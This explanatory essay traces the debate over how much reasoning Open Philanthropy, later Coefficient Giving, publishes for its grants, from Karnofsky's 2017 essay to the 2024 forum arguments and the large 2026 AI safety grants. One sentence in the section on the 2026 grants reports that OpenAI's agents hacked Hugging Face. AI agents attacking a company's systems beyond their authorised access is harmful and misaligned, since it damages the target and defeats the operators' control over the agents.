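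### The large grants of 2026

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on rigorous methods for aligning AI. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from around September, gives the amount, names Geoffrey Irving as the organisation's leader, and describes the grant as a big bet made with "high conviction".

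Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* revealed more about the terms. Only $108 million was a firm commitment, and the other $52 million depended on how well hiring went and how much computing power the work needed. Coefficient Giving would be the only funder at first. The process had taken six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Neither post lists the funder's doubts about the plan or any personal ties between the two organisations. Open Philanthropy had covered both subjects when it gave OpenAI less than a fifth as much.

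In the same post, Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. This time it gave some reasons. It credited Redwood with pioneering important lines of research, and mentioned that Redwood's chief scientist had helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even the amount is hard for outsiders to determine. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 September that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant. The two figures may refer to different grants or periods.

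Growth may explain some of this brevity. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. To move faster, it shortened its investigations and now typically requires approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Shorter investigations probably produce less written reasoning to publish.

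The 226 listed grants from 2025 come to more than four a week. If staff spent 100 hours on each, as Dewey did on MIRI's research alone, the work would take one person about 11 years full-time. Spending ten hours on each grant's page would take one person just over a year, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the funder's AI safety staff at 70. Growth is therefore a good reason not to repeat the MIRI review for every grant, but a weaker reason to leave out a few paragraphs about the largest grants.

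The 2016 policy allowed short pages but did not require them, as the OpenAI writeup shows. Staff could have kept explaining the biggest grants while the number of small ones grew. Grilo's single snapshot cannot separate the effect of the policy from the effect of growth. That would require comparing AI risk grants of similar size from before and after 2016, and tracking how the pages changed as the number of grants rose.

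## Were the reasons good ones? The argument within effective altruism

Growth may explain why later grant pages were so short, but Karnofsky had given other reasons for publishing less. People in effective altruism debated those reasons in early 2017, when he wrote a follow-up essay, and again in 2024, after Grilo counted the paragraphs on Open Philanthropy's grant pages. They disagreed about whether strangers' criticism improves decisions, who benefits from a writeup, and how much harm publishing does.

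### Does public criticism improve decisions?

Karnofsky's *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* appeared on the EA Forum in February 2017. After nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he wrote, he could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the organisation's views. The critics who had changed his mind came from a small group who followed the work closely, knew the subjects well and usually had some relationship with staff. Most other comments were familiar, seemed unreasonable or were hard for staff to understand. He compared this to academia, where outsiders' arguments seldom persuade specialists, and he allowed that the outsiders might sometimes be right.

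One reader defended this view, citing similar experience and guessing that 80% of the useful feedback they had received came from 5% of the people giving it. The reader thought those people would eventually email or meet an organisation, and that it often ended up hiring them. Karnofsky also repeated his worry that careless public statements could put off the best critics.

On 1 March a commenter named John replied that public writing may itself produce well-informed critics. Someone reads a detailed page, becomes interested, learns the subject and gets to know the staff. By the time they say something useful, Karnofsky counts them as an insider. Another commenter, Michael, added that if the most motivated readers always move on to private conversations, public discussion will look useless almost by definition.

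Karnofsky agreed that this had happened in some cases. But he thought it justified only "sharing enough thinking to get potentially helpful people interested", which he thought required much less than explaining every decision and answering every criticism. His answer is reasonable, though neither side knew how much sharing would be enough. A general essay might attract someone interested in AI risk, while a future critic of grantmaking might need to see how staff had judged particular grants.

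John also doubted that poor comments showed outsiders had little to offer. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, read roughly ten thousand applications a year, submitted through an open form, while most venture investors relied on personal introductions. An investor who ignored unsolicited plans would receive few good ones, because founders would not bother to send them. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy had published lists of questions and asked for help with them. He had also discussed the work with many sharp people, who showed him which of his premises were most controversial but rarely raised anything new. He doubted that he would have done better if he had stayed in finance and followed the work only occasionally.

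Vipul Naik, who ran a public database of donations, thought Karnofsky's recent posts were too vague to attract useful criticism. He compared four posts he considered vague, which had received one to eight comments, with four specific ones, which had received seven to 27. Naik had chosen the posts himself, and another reader objected that flawed or controversial posts tend to get more comments than solid ones. Karnofsky replied that the posts Naik found vague covered broader topics, and that he had written them to help readers find where they disagreed with him.

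His rules for responding, though sensible for a busy person, may also have limited what he could learn. He did not feel obliged to read critiques longer than five pages, but a stranger with an unfamiliar argument is the person most likely to need more space. When a long critique lacked a good summary, he usually would not respond to it in a satisfying way. Mentioning Open Philanthropy on the EA Forum did not reliably get an answer either, though asking a direct question on its own blog did.

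Karnofsky acknowledged that his view might have changed simply because Open Philanthropy's staff valued public discussion when they were outsiders who needed information, and valued it less once they were insiders who could usually get what they wanted. He thought this was part of the reason, but less important than the others. A sceptical commenter pointed out that people often become less open to changing course as they gain power, and explain this in many different ways. Karnofsky replied that his stated reasons were only his best guess at the true ones. He also worried that his views would harden, but doubted that public discussion would do much to prevent it.

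GiveWell's experience seems to have been different. In the replies to Grilo in 2024, a commenter called David T said that GiveWell had revised its estimates many times after public feedback and had dropped whole programmes when new evidence undermined the case for them. The dropped programmes do not directly contradict Karnofsky, because the new evidence may have come from a research team rather than from a reader's comment. The revised estimates are closer to what Karnofsky said he could hardly recall, but David T did not name any.

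### Who benefits from a writeup?

Karnofsky's 2017 essay dealt mostly with what public discussion did for Open Philanthropy. Several readers thought he had overlooked the main benefit, which was what it did for them. One said that the organisation's work had saved them from spending months repeating the research, often with worse results. Another always began research on a new area with its conversation notes and "shallow" reviews, which are short first surveys of a cause. A third pointed out that academics publish to spread knowledge as well as to get feedback. On this view, an organisation gains less from outside comments as it becomes more expert, but its writing becomes more useful to others, so a fall in useful comments is no reason to publish less.

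Karnofsky knew he had spent 70 hours on two blog posts, but Open Philanthropy had no record of the months that other researchers saved. He had some sympathy with these readers. He remembered being frustrated when he couldn't find out how important institutions thought, and he wondered how the next generation of informed critics would develop if every serious conversation took place offline.

These readers mostly praised research on whole causes, which Open Philanthropy continued to publish. Their comments therefore support publishing that research, and the conversation notes that became optional in 2016, more than they support publishing a writeup of every grant. Karnofsky told them that the most helpful material generally overlapped little with the riskiest. If he was right, Open Philanthropy could publish most of what readers wanted without the risks that worried him.

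Sharing documents privately helps only some of the people who could use them. One commenter in 2017 had received a set of grant writeups from another foundation, found them extremely useful and asked to post them publicly. The foundation refused, for reasons much like Karnofsky's, and kept sending the writeups to a few like-minded funders. Another reader warned that as effective altruism grew, private sharing would exclude competent people who did not know whom to ask.

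In 2024, David T gave a fuller list of people who might benefit from grant writeups. Applicants could see what Open Philanthropy looked for, and both sides would waste less time on hopeless proposals. Other donors could use the analysis to decide whether to support the same organisations, many of which had room for more money. Foundations outside effective altruism might borrow its methods if they could see them in use.

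Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, doubted that this audience existed. Answering a question from Grilo after the 2024 debate, he said that few people would read longer writeups and that most of those who did could not move much money or change an organisation's decisions. He added that he would probably consider longer pages worth writing if he thought they would improve the giving of many individual donors. Neither man had measured how many donors used such pages, and one-paragraph pages cannot show how much demand there would be for longer ones.

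Other donors became more important in 2024, when Good Ventures announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that it would stop funding several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy invited other funders interested in some of these areas to get in touch. But the announcement did not list all the areas, and a small donor asked for the full list so that people could see where money might now be short. Another commenter gave a partial list based on what they had heard, including wild animal welfare and "digital minds" (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern).

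Oliver Habryka, head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that funders benefit from public reasoning too. In 2026 he told Chen, in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, that rich donors struggle to find anyone they can trust with most of their wealth, because an adviser may have other aims and the results of giving are hard to measure. GiveWell had dealt with this by publishing reasoning that anyone could check. Habryka thought this had helped to win Moskovitz's trust, and that Coefficient Giving had largely abandoned the approach.

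Habryka was planning a rival system for distributing donations, so he had a reason to stress this weakness. His account of the history is also partly a guess, since Tuna already knew GiveWell's work from the inside. But a new donor has no such inside knowledge of Coefficient Giving. Even Moskovitz could not examine everything himself. When Habryka suggested in 2024 that Moskovitz judge Lightcone's work directly if he had the time, Moskovitz answered that time "is precisely the problem".

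David T's last point was that people would judge effective altruism's claims to rigour partly by what Open Philanthropy, the movement's leading grantmaker, showed them. His example was Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped to buy as a conference venue. People were arguing fiercely about the purchase before Open Philanthropy had published even a one-paragraph summary. David T doubted that giving them only the price had increased anyone's confidence in the decision.

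### Are the costs real?

Karnofsky had warned that publishing could damage Open Philanthropy's reputation and its work. In February 2017 Naik complained that Karnofsky had given no examples of this. Naik also thought that writing for the public was slow mainly because writers had not worked out what they wanted to say, and that Karnofsky was wrong to blame readers for it.

Naik also thought that Karnofsky was generalising from a single method, GiveWell's practice of publishing long explanations and waiting for comments. Someone who put a few programs on GitHub, a site where people share and improve code, might get little help from strangers, but this would not show that sharing code is useless. Other kinds of openness include committing in advance to how one will judge a result and publishing data that others can reuse. Open Philanthropy's grants database provided such data, and another researcher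 had already used it to summarise trends in its giving.

Karnofsky replied on 1 March that he was describing his own experience and had not meant to make a general claim about transparency. He conceded that public discussion had done Open Philanthropy little harm and said that its overall effect on the organisation's reputation had been positive. But staff had taken great care over what they published, and he believed that less careful writing would have done damage. On this account, the main drawback of publishing was the time spent preventing harm. This is plausible but hard to test, because Karnofsky could treat the lack of harm as a sign that the care had worked.

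Bollard later gave the kind of example Naik had asked for. His programme used to publish grantees' applications by default, with their permission. The *Guardian*, a British newspaper, applied for money to report on factory farming, and the meat industry used the published proposal to argue that the paper was biased and interested only in the money. Bollard also found that applicants who knew the public would see their proposals either left things out or had to write a second version for publication.

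The *Guardian* case is good evidence that opponents will use what a funder publishes, at least where an industry has money at stake. It is weaker evidence against publishing writeups, because the document was the newspaper's application, and the meat industry could have attacked the grant knowing only its amount and recipient. The problem of applicants withholding information is probably more widespread. Open Philanthropy needs candid applications to make good decisions, and an organisation applying for an AI risk grant has as much reason as an animal charity to leave its weaknesses out of a public document.

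On 31 March 2024 a forum user called MathiasKB, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought them pretty good, predicted that if it published them, a reader would find several factual errors that an expert could have caught. Someone else would call the work irresponsible and demand to know why staff had not replied, and a third person would soon cite the episode as proof that effective altruism's leaders were incompetent. The errors would be real, but MathiasKB thought removing them would take more time than it was worth. If nobody could find a mistake in the published analyses, he would see that as a sign that staff were spending far too long on each one.

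Another user, cata, answered that more information might lead people to judge Open Philanthropy better. GiveWell publishes detailed spreadsheets of its estimates, and a recent magazine article had criticised many of them, but cata did not believe this had lowered readers' opinion of GiveWell. The comparison is imperfect because Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants relied much more on personal judgement, which is easier to mock and harder to defend with a spreadsheet. Still, GiveWell's record shows that a grantmaker can publish mistakes for years and keep its good reputation.

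A third commenter, Jason, questioned MathiasKB's assumption that the errors would not be worth fixing. He argued that finding them could easily justify the effort if even a few were serious enough to change whether a grant went ahead. He also expected an error in a five-paragraph summary to matter more than a typical error in a 30-page analysis, because a summary contains mainly the decisive facts.

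Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy gave away, made comments later in 2024 that support MathiasKB's prediction about how the movement treats its funders. Asked why he would not explain particular decisions about which areas to leave, he wrote that people used additional information as "attack surface area", and concluded: "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." He clarified that he meant attacks from people in effective altruism, whose criticism he found tiring. In 2017, by contrast, Karnofsky had said that accurate public criticism was not a downside for Open Philanthropy and that he would like to see more of it.

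One commenter thought that silence had made this worse, because confusion builds up when a funder explains little, and people then direct it all at the first person who answers questions. Another missed an earlier Open Philanthropy that had seemed to try hard to be straightforward. This commenter thought its recent statements were true but written to be defensible, which made them harder to learn from.

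### The funder's reputation

Habryka believed that by then concern for reputation was affecting the grants themselves. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton, he claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this sharply limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project now had to be obviously safe for the funder's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

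Moskovitz had already objected to this account of his motives. In the 2024 discussion he called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and said he also faced limits on "energy, attention, stress, political influence". He had first told Habryka that a guess about reputation and "weird" projects was "basically right", but took this back because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. When a commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* raised these objections in 2025, Habryka replied that Moskovitz had rejected particular misreadings while confirming the broad picture.

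Habryka had a stake in the matter, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. But Good Ventures had clearly put some subjects off limits. In an October 2025 update, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the foundation was now open to funding work on digital minds again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects.

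The change Habryka described happened about seven years after Karnofsky's 2016 post, so it cannot have caused the original decision, but it makes the lack of explanations matter more. An outsider who sees that Open Philanthropy has never funded a certain kind of AI work might conclude that its experts thought the work was poor, when the foundation had simply ruled it out. A commenter in 2024 knew several people who had treated the organisation's priorities as a guide for their own money or careers, and wanted Open Philanthropy to say more clearly when a decision reflected the particular views of its funders and leaders.

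### Proposed compromises

Most critics in 2024 wanted much less than a return to the old policy. Jason pointed out that many lengths were possible between one paragraph and a full internal analysis, and Grilo said he wanted longer pages only for large grants. A few paragraphs could give the main reason for a grant, the main doubt about it and any personal ties. Staff would still have to agree the wording with the grantee, which Bollard counted among the main drawbacks of longer pages.

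David T suggested publishing sections of the application, which he thought would take almost no extra work. Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, already asked applicants to post their proposals publicly. Austin Chen of Manifund estimated that these contained about 70% of what a grantmaker knew, and that at least 80% of applications in effective altruism would be suitable for posting. But Bollard's programme had tried this and given it up. 1Day Sooner, a health advocacy group, published its own proposal to Open Philanthropy with small redactions. A representative thought that making this the default would probably be good, but warned that advocacy groups might have to be less candid, and that publishing only some proposals could draw attention to the controversial ones that were missing. Applications also leave out the funder's reasoning, which Grilo had asked for.

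The objection about workload is stronger for funders that make many small grants. Linch, who worked at EA Funds, said that one of its four funds made about 200 grants a year and that the whole organisation had only two full-time employees. He expected that full reports would require him to write 500 to 1,000 pages a year. Chen estimated that Open Philanthropy had about 120 staff, so the argument applies less strongly to it.

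Jason proposed that the funder explain a random tenth of its grants, chosen only after it had made its decisions. Readers could then judge the usual quality of its work without a writeup of every grant, and staff could not present only their best cases. Grilo thought this would be worth more than half as much as detailed writeups of every grant, and wanted larger grants to have a higher chance of selection. Jason worried that grantmakers would then know which decisions they were likely to have to defend, and preferred a smaller adjustment for size. Coefficient Giving listed 226 AI safety grants for 2025, so a tenth would have meant about 23 writeups. But a random draw would sometimes pick a grant too sensitive to discuss, and if staff could skip it, the sample would no longer be random.

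Some months after Grilo's post, another forum user suggested that Open Philanthropy show its analyses to outside researchers, forecasters and charity executives who had signed confidentiality agreements. Open Philanthropy had already used outside reviewers to assess MIRI's research in 2016, though it published some of those reviews. Confidential reviewers could catch factual mistakes without exposing a grantee or starting an argument on the forum, but applicants and other donors would still have only the one-paragraph page.
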